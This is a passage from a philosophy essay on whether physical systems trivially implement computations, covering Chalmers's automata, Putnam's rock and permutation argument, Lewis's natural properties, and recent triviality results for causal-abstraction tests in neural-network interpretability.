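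A related objection concerns automata without inputs, which Chalmers had offered as another way to describe people who are blind, deaf and paralysed, since their brains still have many parts that would respond to changes in one another. Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, suggests that finite combinatorial-state automata without inputs have trivial implementations very like those they were meant to avoid. Separate clocks in separate regions can match any one run of such an automaton. Chalmers can exclude the clocks only by requiring an implementation to cover the mixed combinations as well.

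### Whether one formalism covers every computation

Chalmers intended his account to cover computation in general. To apply it to a Turing machine, for example, we would translate the machine into a combinatorial-state automaton with one component for the head's internal state and one for each square of the tape. Sprevak objects that a translation can preserve what a machine computes without preserving how it does so. A Turing machine separates control in the head from data on the tape, and the head has to pass over the squares in between to reach a distant one. In the translation, the head and the squares are all just components, and the rule for any component may depend directly on any other component.

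We could add labels for control and data, but other kinds of machine are organized differently and would need different labels. Sprevak's examples include MOSAIC, a model of how the brain controls movement, which changes continuously and has no common clock. Brown similarly objects that combinatorial-state automata don't represent algorithms clearly and can do any computation in a single step. For example, a rule could map the digits of two numbers directly to the digits of their product, without using any method of multiplication. Brown adds that, without further restrictions, these automata could even "compute" uncomputable functions. Miłkowski (2011) largely agrees with Chalmers's structural analysis but thinks Chalmers pays too little attention to what is being implemented.

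These objections don't help anyone who wants to show that rocks compute everything, because a rock is even less likely to implement a Turing machine if the head and the tape must also be physically different kinds of parts. The objections matter more to cognitive scientists, who want to know which method a brain uses as well as which list of values it goes through.

Sprevak's remaining challenge to Chalmers is to explain the relation that maps physical states to abstract ones. If this relation depends on minds, so does computation, and if it requires abstract objects to exist, the account depends on a disputed view about mathematics. The same worry applies to measurement, which pairs physical states with numbers, yet few people conclude that a rock's temperature depends on minds. Sprevak replies that Chalmers keeps representation out of his account because representation is poorly understood,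 and should hold mapping to the same standard.

Scheutz (2001), in *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?*, argues that definitions based on a one-to-one correspondence between physical and computational states are untenable, and proposes using bisimulation instead. Two systems are bisimilar if we can pair their states so that each system can match every step of the other and arrive at a paired state. Several states of one system may be paired with a single state of the other. For instance, the coke machine that distinguishes a 10c coin from two 5c coins is bisimilar to the one that doesn't. Scheutz accepts that systems with different causal complexity could then count as computationally alike, and he considers the consequences for functionalism unclear. A functionalist who thinks that a mind requires a particular inner structure would have reason to object to using bisimulation.

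### Several minds in one system

Shagrir argues that even theories of implementation designed to avoid Putnam's conclusion are consistent with the weaker result that the laws of nature permit a system to implement different complex automata at the same time. He thinks this is a problem for computational sufficiency.

Chalmers accepts that one object could have several minds. If a future computer ran two sufficiently complex AI programs at once, he would expect two minds, and he suggests attributing a mind to a system together with an automaton, not to the system alone. He answers Searle's Chinese room in the same way. The man's brain implements one automaton, and the marks on paper that he manipulates implement another, so the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't settle whether the second system understands it. The idea of two minds in one object is easier to accept when the two automata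 depend on different parts or different causal processes. If the same process implemented both, a believer in sufficiency would have to say that it produced two minds merely because two mappings fit it.

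## A triviality theorem for neural networks

Philosophers have had to argue about a rock's microscopic states in the abstract because nobody can inspect a rock molecule by molecule. Researchers have also met the triviality problem in artificial neural networks, which they can inspect completely. A neural network passes numbers through successive layers of units called neurons, and the number a neuron holds during a run is its activation. Training adjusts the connections between layers until the network gives good outputs, but it doesn't explain how the network produces them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work that out, so they need to know when a network implements a particular algorithm.

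Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a popular test for whether a network implements an algorithm is trivial in its most liberal form. A network that performs a task then counts as implementing every algorithm for the task that it has the capacity for.

### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

The test comes from a theory called causal abstraction. An algorithm describes a network if we can match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network so that changing a variable has the same effect in the algorithm as changing the matching part has in the network. Like Chalmers's strong conditionals, this requirement covers more than what happens on ordinary runs. The variables also resemble the components of his combinatorial-state automata.

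One example is a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. It involves two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. One algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, and then compares the two results.

Researchers test whether a network uses this algorithm with interchange interventions, which copy a value from one run into another. Suppose that only the first pair matches on one input, and only the second pair matches on another. The correct answer is "no" for both. If we copy the algorithm's result for the first pair from the second run into the first, neither pair counts as matching, so the algorithm outputs "yes". When we copy the corresponding part of the network's activations and let the remaining layers finish the run, the network should also output "yes". Interchange-intervention accuracy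 is the proportion of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

The difficulty is to find the corresponding part. Suppose a layer has two neurons with these activations:

| First pair | Second pair | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | 2 | 0 | yes |
| match | no match | 0 | 2 | no |
| no match | match | 0 | −2 | no |
| no match | no match | −2 | 0 | yes |

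Our two runs are in the middle rows. Copying neuron 1 changes nothing, because its activation is 0 in both. Copying neuron 2 reproduces the other run, so the output is still "no". But the sum of the two activations is 2 when the first pair matches and −2 when it doesn't, and neuron 1 minus neuron 2 does the same for the second pair. If we copy only the sum, we get a sum of −2 and a difference of −2, so the activations are −2 and 0, and the network outputs "yes".

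The function that turns the two activations into their sum and difference is an alignment map, an invertible function that re-describes a network's activations so that we can match them to an algorithm's variables. It must be invertible so that, after altering the new description, we can turn it back into activations and continue the run. This map is linear because it only adds and subtracts multiples of the activations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* recounts that earlier researchers could not match groups of neurons in a network trained on the pairs task to the algorithm's variables until they rotated the activations with a linear map. Most research of this kind uses linear maps, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them.

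### The theorem and its proof

Sutter and colleagues considered what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function. Their Theorem 1 is that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input disappears on the way.
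3. For every layer and every possible output, some activations of that layer lead to that output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the correct output for every input.

The theorem covers all interventions that copy values from other runs, including runs that already contain swaps. It doesn't allow any relabelling of the network's inputs or outputs.

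The proof is easiest to follow for an algorithm with one intermediate variable. We number the inputs, and the alignment map sends the activations for input 17 to (17, 17), those for input 42 to (42, 42), and so on. The first entry stands for the algorithm's variable. Because it identifies the input, we can calculate the variable's correct value from it.

We copy the first entry from input 42 into the run on input 17, which gives (42, 17). No ordinary run produces this pair, so we can choose which activations it stands for. To choose them, we run the algorithm on input 17 with the variable's value from input 42. If the algorithm outputs "yes", we let (42, 17) stand for some activations that make the network output "yes", which exist by the third condition. We do the same for every other mixed pair. There are countably many mixed pairs and uncountably many suitable activations, so each pair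 can have its own and the map stays invertible. For larger algorithms, the proof repeats this layer by layer.

The first entry works much like an input memory, and whoever constructs the map has to run the algorithm for every possible swap. The computing therefore happens outside the system, so Copeland's complaint about the wall applies here too. The network only has to give correct outputs on ordinary runs and be able to produce any output from suitable activations. The proof doesn't depend on how the network arrives at its answers.

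In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard call this "an even stronger triviality argument" than Putnam's. It is stronger because the match survives interventions on the intermediate variables, whereas a slight breeze could break the match between Putnam's rock and a computation. But the argument applies to fewer systems, because the network must already solve the task. In this respect it is closer to Putnam's result about automata with inputs and outputs. Two large networks with the same correct behaviour implement the same algorithms, however differently they work inside. A network that sorts lists would implement both selection sort and mergesort if it were large enough.

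The theorem also avoids the explosive growth that made Chalmers's copying construction physically impossible, because it treats activations as real numbers, and a single real number can encode any amount of information. Actual computers store each activation with limited precision, so the theorem doesn't apply to them exactly. Experiments are needed to learn whether anyone can find such maps for actual networks.

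### What the experiments found

Sutter and colleagues tried matching variables to individual neurons, then tried using linear maps, and then non-linear maps. Each non-linear map was an invertible neural network, which they could make more powerful by enlarging it. They trained the maps on many swaps and measured interchange-intervention accuracy on new swaps.

The first experiment used the task about two pairs and a three-layer network that answered over 99% of the questions correctly. With linear maps, the algorithm that checks both pairs fitted the third layer much worse than the earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network kept its intermediate results. With non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted all three layers almost perfectly, so this evidence disappeared. The most powerful maps reached over 80% accuracy on randomly initialised, untrained networks, where guessing would give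 about 50%.

In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a network to use a particular algorithm, so they knew which one it used. The task was to answer "yes" if the second of three pairs matched and at least one of the others did too. One algorithm checks whether the first and second pairs both match, then whether the second and third both do, and answers "yes" if either check succeeds. Another checks whether the first or third pair matches and combines the result with a check of the second. The two always give the same answer. Linear maps fitted the first algorithm, which the network had been trained to use, almost perfectly and the second only about 75% of the time. Non-linear maps fitted both almost equally well, so a researcher who switched to them from linear maps would no longer have been able to identify the right algorithm.

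One algorithm for the task about two pairs stores a copy of the first object and does everything else in a single step. Accuracy stayed near 50% with every map tried for this algorithm, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists if the network meets the conditions. Sutter and colleagues checked 1,280,000 random inputs and found no two with the same activations, so the network had apparently not lost the information about the first object. A non-linear map reached over 99% accuracy on its training data with 1,000 examples, but no more than 55% with 1,280,000. They concluded that the map was probably too small to represent such a complicated function. Inputs that agreed about which pairs matched also had very similar activations, which would make it hard for a map to recover the exact object.

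The other main experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Each model receives a short text in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The correct continuation is "Juana". The algorithm records in a single intermediate variable whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

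Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned this task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of all four sizes, and did so perfectly when the models were untrained. The largest model began to succeed at the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most powerful map was nearly perfect throughout the model's training. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance much more closely and was nearly perfect only when training was complete.

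### Why untrained models pass the test

The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, because they don't solve the task. On a run without a swap, converting the activations into the new description and back changes nothing, so an untrained model still outputs the wrong name where the algorithm outputs the right one. Strictly speaking, then, the algorithm is not an abstraction of the model. The experiments didn't reveal this because every test included a swap, which let the map change the activations. The map had probably learned to do the task itself. Sutter and colleagues suspect this even of some linear maps, which scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

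Sutter and colleagues also warn that the map in their proof is an extreme case of overfitting, in which a function fits the examples used to build it without capturing any general pattern. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but used names that also appeared in training. When they used different names for training and testing, even non-linear maps failed on the untrained model with 410 million parameters. On the trained model, a non-linear map was still perfect and a linear one was reasonably accurate.

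This is good evidence that the trained model has some structure that the untrained one lacks. But success on new inputs isn't enough to show that a network uses a particular algorithm. In the experiment with three pairs, non-linear maps fitted the algorithm that the network had not learned to use, even on freshly generated test inputs.

Researchers could block the theorem by allowing only linear maps, but they would then be assuming that networks store information linearly, and some don't. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, which store a symbol's identity as a direction in the space of activations and its position in the sequence as an order of magnitude. Researchers must therefore choose between an assumption that may be false and a trivial test, which Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. They know of no principled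 way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

### Implementation without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept the liberal notion of implementation, including its consequence that a network implements many algorithms. They illustrate this consequence with a circuit for the task about two pairs. One component records whether the first pair matches, and another computes the answer directly from all four objects. No component records whether the second pair matches, but we can work this out from the other two components. The second pair matches exactly when the answer is "yes" if the first pair matches, and exactly when the answer is "no" if it doesn't. We can therefore use an alignment map to re-describe the circuit as one that checks both pairs and compares the results.

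The re-description makes it complicated to change only the result for the first pair. We would have to fix one component and rewire the other so that it no longer responded to that pair. Many people would say that the circuit doesn't really use the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that we can still control the circuit exactly as the algorithm describes, and on their view of causal explanation this control is what matters. They suggest reading the theorem's proof as a recipe for controlling a network in terms of any algorithm we like.

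Geiger, Harding and Icard deny, however, that every true claim about implementation explains much. If we wanted to explain only one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time, they think we could hardly ask for more than control. But usually we also want to know what the system will do with new inputs or after further training. If a child does the task with shapes and faces by checking each pair and comparing the results, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows pointing up and down too. A contrived mapping built from the child's answers about faces would give no reason to expect this. They therefore ask for mappings that generalize when the aim is explanation, and allow that the right restrictions may differ between brains and artificial networks. They cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help to predict whether a language model will cope with variations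 on a task, such as a question about prices in an unfamiliar currency.

They also say that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the required maps even with invertible neural networks. That is true of the algorithm that copies the first object, but non-linear maps fitted several other algorithms almost perfectly, so the difficulty of finding contrived maps does little to prevent triviality.

Their position works well for researchers, who can choose a standard that suits their purpose. It is less helpful to a believer in computational sufficiency, because whether a network has a mind shouldn't depend on what anyone wants to predict. If the liberal notion were the right standard for having a mind, any two networks that met the theorem's conditions and behaved alike would have the same mind, and functionalism would again reduce to behaviourism.

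### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features* (2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed that even linear maps can fit an algorithm that a network doesn't use. They invented a rule that no competent language model follows, under which a sentence about a man takes a singular verb and a sentence about a woman takes a plural one.

An example shows how a linear map can seem to find this rule. Suppose one neuron is at −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, but affects nothing later in the network. Another neuron controls the verb, which is "is" when the neuron is negative and "are" when it is positive. After "the man next to the counter" the activations are −1 and −0.5, and after "the woman next to the counter" they are 1 and −0.5. The network correctly outputs "is" both times.

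We re-describe the activations by their sum and difference, as before. The man's sentence has a sum of −1.5 and a difference of −0.5, and the woman's has a sum of 0.5 and a difference of 1.5. If we copy the woman's sum into the man's run, we get a sum of 0.5 and a difference of −0.5, which correspond to activations of 0 and 0.5. The verb neuron is now positive, so the model outputs "are". Gender appears to control the verb only because the map combines two unrelated neurons.

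Sutter and colleagues call such a spurious connection a parasite feature. They proved that an invertible linear map can create a parasite feature whenever one direction in activation space separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. A similar theorem with stricter conditions holds for rotations. They then found the connection between gender and verbs in a Pythia model with a billion parameters, using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two dimensions.

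Their other main example is a plausible hypothesis about arithmetic, unlike the rule about gender. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 from the units to the tens. Searches using rotations had found no variable for this carry in Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters that adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly. The slightly more flexible map found one, and swapping its value could change the answer from 91 to 81. But when Sutter and colleagues deleted the two dimensions that the map had used, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model evidently didn't need those dimensions for addition, although the researchers note that language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The same kind of map could also make the carry signal change the answer by amounts other than ten.

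Better tests can catch some of these errors. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, compared over thirty measures of whether an explanation is valid, using simulated systems that included a gas and a microprocessor. In six controlled tests with deliberately faulty explanations, interchange-intervention accuracy detected only two of the faults. It checks a system's outputs, so it can miss errors in the intermediate variables. Their own measure also disturbs the parts of the system that an explanation treats as irrelevant, and detected all six. But it evaluates a map already supplied, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a complicated enough contrived map could still pass.

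## Putnam's permutation argument about reference and its computational parallel

Someone who fits a network to an algorithm it doesn't use, or a rock to the automaton M, starts with the structure they want and then chooses a correspondence that produces it. Putnam used the same method on language before he used it on computation. In *Models and Reality* (1980) and the book *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he asked what makes a word refer to one thing and not another.

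### Shuffling what words refer to

Suppose a language has three names, "Felix", "Rex" and "the oak", and two predicates, "is a cat" and "chases". Felix is a cat, Rex is a dog that chases Felix, and the oak is a tree. We now shuffle the objects, sending Felix to Rex, Rex to the oak, and the oak to Felix, and we change what every expression applies to in the same way:

| Expression | Ordinarily applies to | Applies after the shuffle to |
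|---|---|---|
| "Felix" | Felix | Rex |
| "Rex" | Rex | the oak |
| "the oak" | the oak | Felix |
| "is a cat" | Felix | Rex |
| "chases" | Rex and Felix, in that order | the oak and Rex, in that order |

"Felix is a cat" is still true, because "Felix" now refers to Rex and "is a cat" now applies to Rex. "Rex chases Felix" is also still true. "Rex" now refers to the oak, and "chases" no longer has its English meaning but applies to the oak and Rex, in that order. "Rex is a cat" is still false. Sentences containing "something" or "everything" also keep their truth values, because the shuffle neither adds nor removes objects.

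The same method works for any number of objects and predicates. A predicate applies to an object before the shuffle exactly when it applies to that object's replacement afterwards. So we could not work out what the words refer to even from a complete list of the true sentences. Putnam gave a general version in the appendix to his 1981 book, and *Putnam's model theoretic argument* (Iseda 1997) illustrates it with three words and five objects.

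Putnam also extended the argument to other possible worlds. "A cat is on a mat" can keep its truth value in every possible world even if, in the actual world, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" refers to trees. To show this, he let the references vary from world to world. In a world with cats on mats but no cherries on trees, for example, "cat" refers to cats.

### The model-theoretic argument

The permutation argument starts with sentences that are already true, but Putnam's model-theoretic argument gives a way to interpret almost any consistent theory so that it is true. A model of a theory is a collection of objects, together with an assignment of references that makes all the theory's sentences true. Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent theory in first-order logic, the standard logic of "not", "and", "some" and "every", has a model. If the model has as many objects as the world, we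 can pair their objects one to one. We then take the objects each word refers to in the model and let the word refer to their real partners instead, which makes the theory true of the world.

Putnam aimed this argument at metaphysical realists, who hold that even an ideal scientific theory might be false. An ideal theory would agree with every observation and have every virtue scientists look for, such as simplicity. Putnam kept the references of words for observable objects fixed, so that these words still fit all the observations, and let the other references shift. The ideal theory is then true under an interpretation that meets every observational and theoretical requirement. He asked what could make this interpretation the wrong one.

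Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, pointed out that the argument hardly needs advanced logic. Almost any world can satisfy almost any theory if the theory is consistent and the world contains enough things. Lewis found Putnam's conclusion incredible and looked for the mistaken premise. He also credited Newman with anticipating the argument in 1928.

### Newman's objection to Russell

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell held that we can know the structure of the unperceived physical world but not its intrinsic qualities. *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928) illustrates shared structure with the example of a group of people, some of whom know each other. We can map the group by drawing a dot for each person and a line between each pair of acquaintances. The dots and the people then have the same structure, although being joined by a line is nothing like being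 acquainted.

Newman objected that this would leave us knowing almost nothing about the world except how many things it contains. Any collection of the right size has a relation with the required structure, because we can define one by listing the pairs we want. In his example, the relation links one of four objects to each of the other three and holds between no other pairs.

Russell could have replied that a mere list of pairs isn't a real relation. Newman anticipated this objection by naming the first object with a Latin letter and the others with Greek letters. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" then links the same pairs, and although it is trivial, it is more than a list. Russell would then have had to say that the world's structure comes from an important relation, but Newman saw no way to compare the importance of relations when all we know about them is which things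 they link.

Calling the relation "causal" doesn't help either, if "causal" is only a name for whatever relation produces the structure. Newman concluded that Russell had to allow direct knowledge of one particular relation, such as causal proximity, and could then claim to know the world's structure under that relation. Scholars still dispute how Russell took the objection. Landini argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that the published text of Russell's reply to Newman lacks a crucial "not".

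### An automaton's table as a relation

Newman's method gives any four physical states the structure of M's table. For example, we can label a rock's temperatures of 10, 11, 12 and 13 degrees as A, B, C and D. Let R be the relation that holds from 10 to 11, from 11 to 12, from 12 to 10, from 13 to 11, and between no other pairs. The four temperatures have exactly M's structure under R. The same method works for any other four-state automaton.

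But R does not describe how the rock changes. It relates 12 degrees to 10 degrees even if the rock never cools. Even the simple mapping account requires that one physical state actually follow another.

There are 24 ways to assign the four labels to the spring-driven pointer's four positions, but with the relation fixed in this way, only the original one fits M. For example, suppose we swap two labels, so that stop 1 is D and the side slot is A. The pointer still moves from stop 3 to stop 1, but this is now a move from C to D, and M's table sends C to A. In the permutation argument, we would restore the match by changing what "moves to" refers to. We can't do that here, because implementation depends on how the pointer actually moves.

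Putnam's construction for the rock also respects the order of events in time. The seven regions through which the rock passes form a line, while M's trace loops, so the two could not match if each region had its own label. Putnam produced the loop by joining regions with "or", so he relied on the freedom to group states as he liked rather than the freedom to choose a relation.

Implementing a computation also requires the right causal dependence between physical states. The strong conditionals exclude Putnam's rock, although a clock and a dial satisfy them for inputless automata, again by grouping states. When an automaton has separate parts, each part of the physical system must also respond to the others. A system can have plenty of distinct states without the right dependence between them, so Newman's conclusion that structure fixes only the number of things doesn't carry over to computation.

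### "Just more theory"

A natural reply to the permutation argument is that causation connects words with things. People use the name "Felix" as they do because of Felix, not Rex. Putnam answered that this only adds a sentence to our theory, such as "'Felix' refers to the thing that causes people to use that name". We can reinterpret "causes" along with everything else, so that it links Rex to people's uses of "Felix", which makes the new sentence true too.

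Putnam said that a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory". He thought it could fix what words refer to only if "metaphysical glue" already attached the word "causes" to one particular relation. He gave the same answer to people who appealed to counterfactuals, since we can also reinterpret the words that state what would have happened.

Lewis replied that an interpretation can make a theory about a constraint true without conforming to the constraint. If reference requires a causal link, "Felix" doesn't refer to Rex, because Rex isn't linked to the name in the right way. This holds whatever the word "causes" refers to. Lewis admitted that nobody can win a debate with Putnam like this, because every answer consists of words and Putnam can always ask what fixes their reference. But an answer that can't win under those rules may still be correct.

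Putnam held that "we interpret our languages or nothing does", so a constraint on reference could only come from something we say or think. Lewis blamed the paradox on this premise. In his view, what we say and think doesn't even settle how reference works.

Putnam's reply has little force against a causal condition on implementation, whoever is right about language. Chalmers requires that one physical state cause the next, not that a sentence containing the word "cause" be true under some interpretation. Reinterpreting the word would not give a rock a spring like the pointer's. Copeland's account is more exposed to the reply because he defined implementation in terms of the truth of a set of axioms, so he had to exclude non-standard meanings.

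The indeterminacy of reference gives no special reason to doubt that computation is objective. A follower of Putnam could object that any definition of implementation consists of words, whose references are also indeterminate. But the same objection would apply to the statement that a rock weighs two kilograms, and to everything that Putnam's own proof says about fields and boundaries.

The permutation argument is a greater threat to computational theories of what thoughts are about. Putnam discussed "mentalese", a hypothetical language in which the brain computes. He argued that if the brain's program is all there is to its understanding of mentalese, nothing determines which outside things the words of mentalese refer to, because a program deals only with what is inside the computer. One can accept this and still think there is a definite fact about which program the brain runs.

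### Lewis's natural properties

Lewis's own solution concerns the things that words refer to, and he took it from a suggestion by the philosopher G. H. Merrill. On a liberal view of properties, the members of any class, however miscellaneous, have a property in common, so any two things share infinitely many properties. Lewis remarked that "too much structure is no better than none", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*.

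In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) argued that a small minority of properties are natural, meaning that things that share them are objectively similar. Physicists discover the most natural properties, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions needed to connect them to these. Being green is fairly natural, and more natural than being "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then.

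For Lewis, the correct interpretation of a language best balances giving words natural references with making what people say true. Suppose we pair each cat with a dog and swap them. "Cat" would then refer to dogs, a class about as natural as cats. But "weighs over ten kilograms" would apply to dogs whose partner cats are that heavy, cats whose partner dogs are that heavy, and all other things of that weight. This property is much less natural than weighing over ten kilograms, so Lewis's account favors the ordinary interpretation.

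Philosophers disagree about how far Lewis meant this as his own theory of meaning. In *Lewis on magnetism*, Schwarz (2019) disagrees with Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride and maintains that it was never Lewis's considered view.

State a of Putnam's rock seems to lack naturalness, since it joins three separate minutes of the rock's history. *New Work* also suggests that a causal condition on implementation might exclude such groupings without a further rule, because Lewis thought causation itself depends on natural properties.

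Lewis gives the example of a hot skillet that melts some butter. The rapid motion of the skillet's molecules causes the melting. We can also say that the skillet has whatever property plays the role of heat in our world. Lewis denied that this describes a second event that also melts the butter, because the property is too disjunctive and depends too much on what happens elsewhere. By similar reasoning, being in state a may be too disjunctive to cause anything.

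Lewis argued that laws of nature need natural properties too. He took the laws to be the regularities in the true theory that best combines simplicity with information. If any predicate were allowed, we could invent a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds exactly like ours. The single axiom "everything is F" would then imply every truth, and every accidental regularity would count as a law.

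This part of Lewis's philosophy is controversial. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* (Eddon and Meacham 2015) examines versions of his accounts of laws, causation, counterfactuals and reference that don't rely on natural properties.

### Whether naturalness can do the work

Lewis's naturalness is a candidate for the objective distinction that Chalmers doubted anyone could draw. Putnam called Lewis's talk of elite classes "spooky", but Lewis replied that physicists already claim to discover which properties are special.

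Still, an account of implementation needs more from naturalness than an account of reference does. Interpretations of a word compete, so one only needs to be more natural than the others. Some computational descriptions compete in the same way. Lewis discussed Saul Kripke's example of quaddition, which agrees with addition for small numbers but gives 5 whenever a number exceeds a certain bound. If the bound is higher than any number a pocket calculator can accept, all of the calculator's answers fit both functions. Lewis said that a person adds rather than quadds because quaddition is less natural, since its definition needs an extra "or", and the same reason applies to the calculator.

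But most mappings don't compete, since a laptop can run a text editor and a clock program at once. To exclude a contrived mapping, we have to say how natural a grouping must be, not just which grouping is more natural. Lewis accepted that the balance between naturalness and truth is vague and that reference is therefore somewhat indeterminate. This vagueness is harder to accept if it affects whether something has a mind.

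A threshold based on the length of definitions might also fall in the wrong place. When a clock and a dial implement M, the first column gives the label A to positions 1, 4, 7 and so on, which are each one more than a multiple of three. The recording box is in its even state when its record contains an even number of 1s. Both definitions are short, whereas the physical definition of a value in a laptop's virtual memory could be very long because the value moves around.

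Naturalness is a better objection to contrived mappings when the automaton is complicated. To say which records in the fake prime-tester correspond to a given state, we would probably have to include the whole method of testing for primes in the definition. We could define a genuine prime-tester's states by the conditions of its working parts, without including that method.

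## Proposals for excluding contrived mappings

Lewis expected physics to show which groupings of physical states are natural. Hemmo and Shenker doubt that it can, and their doubts affect every attempt to restrict the mappings that count as implementation.

### Why physics may not choose a grouping

Statistical mechanics explains the behaviour of large systems, such as gases, by the motions of their particles. A microstate is the exact state of all the particles. A macrovariable is a partial description of the microstate, such as the volume of the gas, and a macrostate is a set of microstates that share such a description. Since there are infinitely many partial descriptions, every microstate belongs to infinitely many macrostates. Physicists favour the macrovariables that follow useful regularities, such as the ideal gas law. Hemmo and Shenker reply that other macrovariables may also follow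 regularities, which we miss because our senses and instruments don't respond to those macrovariables.

Hemmo and Shenker argue that a system implements a computation when its physical changes fit a grouping of its microstates. Engineers usually choose the grouping first. They decide, for example, that a screen's pixels must be large enough to see, and then build a machine whose changes suit that grouping. Putnam started with the rock's changes and chose a grouping to suit them. Physics gives no reason to prefer either procedure, so Hemmo and Shenker regard Putnam's result as a consequence of statistical mechanics.

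Their own multiple-computations theorem states that some systems carry out several computations at once through the same physical process, even if we add causal, counterfactual or other conditions to the mapping. The voltage gate that computes both "and" and "or" is a simple example. The theorem doesn't imply that a rock computes everything, but anyone who accepts computational sufficiency still has to say which of a brain's computations is the mind.

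One proposal is that a system's surroundings determine which computation it implements. Muscles, for example, respond to only some features of the brain's activity, and perhaps those features determine what the brain computes. Hemmo and Shenker object that the surroundings, like the brain, have many macrovariables. An electromagnetic interaction may link one feature of the surroundings to one feature of the brain, while gravity links a different pair. Adding a third system to determine which link matters raises the same question about that system.

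Hemmo and Shenker think this regress stops only if some macrovariable of an observer's brain is identical with the observer's experience. This solution is a serious problem for functionalists because it rules out multiple realizability. Schweizer's Martian and robot could share a human's mental state only if they shared the physical macrovariable. The only alternative Hemmo and Shenker see is to let behaviour determine which computation a system performs, and they agree with Putnam that this leads to behaviourism.

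The regress is a difficulty for anyone who wants each system to implement exactly one computation. Excluding contrived mappings requires less, since a condition could leave a laptop with several computations and still exclude the rock as an implementation of M. The groupings that Hemmo and Shenker treat alike also differ physically. A switch can detect that the spring-driven pointer is at stop 1, whereas a device that detected state a of Putnam's rock would need a record of three separate minutes of the rock's history.

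### Mappings that do all the work

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, discusses the claim that a waterfall can play chess. The construction, slightly adapted, has three steps:

1. Pair each chess position with a different initial state of the waterfall.
2. Let the water fall. In classical physics, different initial states lead to different final states.
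3. Label each final state with a good move for the position that led to it.

The labels now supply a good move for every position, including positions that nobody ever gives the waterfall. But someone has to work out those moves to write the labels, whereas with a chess computer we only have to enter the position and read the screen.

Aaronson suggests comparing a chess program that can consult the waterfall with one that can't. He conjectures that for any program that consults the waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and needs about the same time and memory. If so, the waterfall contributes nothing to the chess, regardless of what any observer thinks.

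The same idea counts against Putnam's rock and the box that records its inputs. We have to run the automaton ourselves to label their states, so we learn nothing about the automaton by looking at the rock or the box afterwards.

However, the test works best for hard problems. M is so simple that we could follow it in our heads as easily as we could watch the pointer, so the pointer saves us almost no work either. Complexity theorists usually avoid this difficulty by studying how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, but a particular rock or brain has a fixed size. Aaronson's comparison also concerns what we can get out of a system. We can type a remark to Block's conversation tree and read a sensible reply, so the tree passes easily even if it lacks the inner organization of a mind.

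According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tyler Millhouse (2019) proposed that the right mappings minimize the length of the shortest program that produces the computational description from the physical one. For the pointer, the program needs to list only four positions and their labels. For Putnam's rock, it would also need a detailed record of seven minutes of the rock's history, or enough information to calculate that history.

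The length of a program depends on the language. In a language with a single word for state a, Putnam's mapping would be short. A standard theorem limits this problem by showing that the lengths of the shortest programs for the same task in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Suppose the translator takes 10,000 bits. Changing the language could then reverse the order of two mappings that take 200 and 300 bits, but not of two that take one million and two million. The choice of language therefore matters much less for an automaton complex enough to describe a mind than for M. But the theorem assumes that both languages start from the same physical description, so we still have to choose which physical quantities that description includes. Lewis's natural properties are one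 candidate.

Deciding how short a mapping must be is harder. Choosing the shortest mapping doesn't work, because every system has a very short mapping to the automaton with a single state. A fixed limit, like a threshold for naturalness, might be set in the wrong place. A few lines of code are enough to test for primes, so a limit that excluded Chalmers's fake prime-tester might also exclude a laptop, whose mapping must account for its operating system and virtual memory. Researchers who allow only linear alignment maps for neural networks set a limit of this kind and risk missing algorithms that a network really uses.

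Putnam's theorem seems to imply that any material would do equally well for unconventional computing, the attempt to compute with unusual physical systems such as chemical reactions. Konkoli (2015), in *A Perspective on Putnam’s Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation*, weighs simplicity against usefulness by defining the natural implementation as the one that gives the most computing power at the lowest realisation cost. The paper also presents a general algorithm for finding it.

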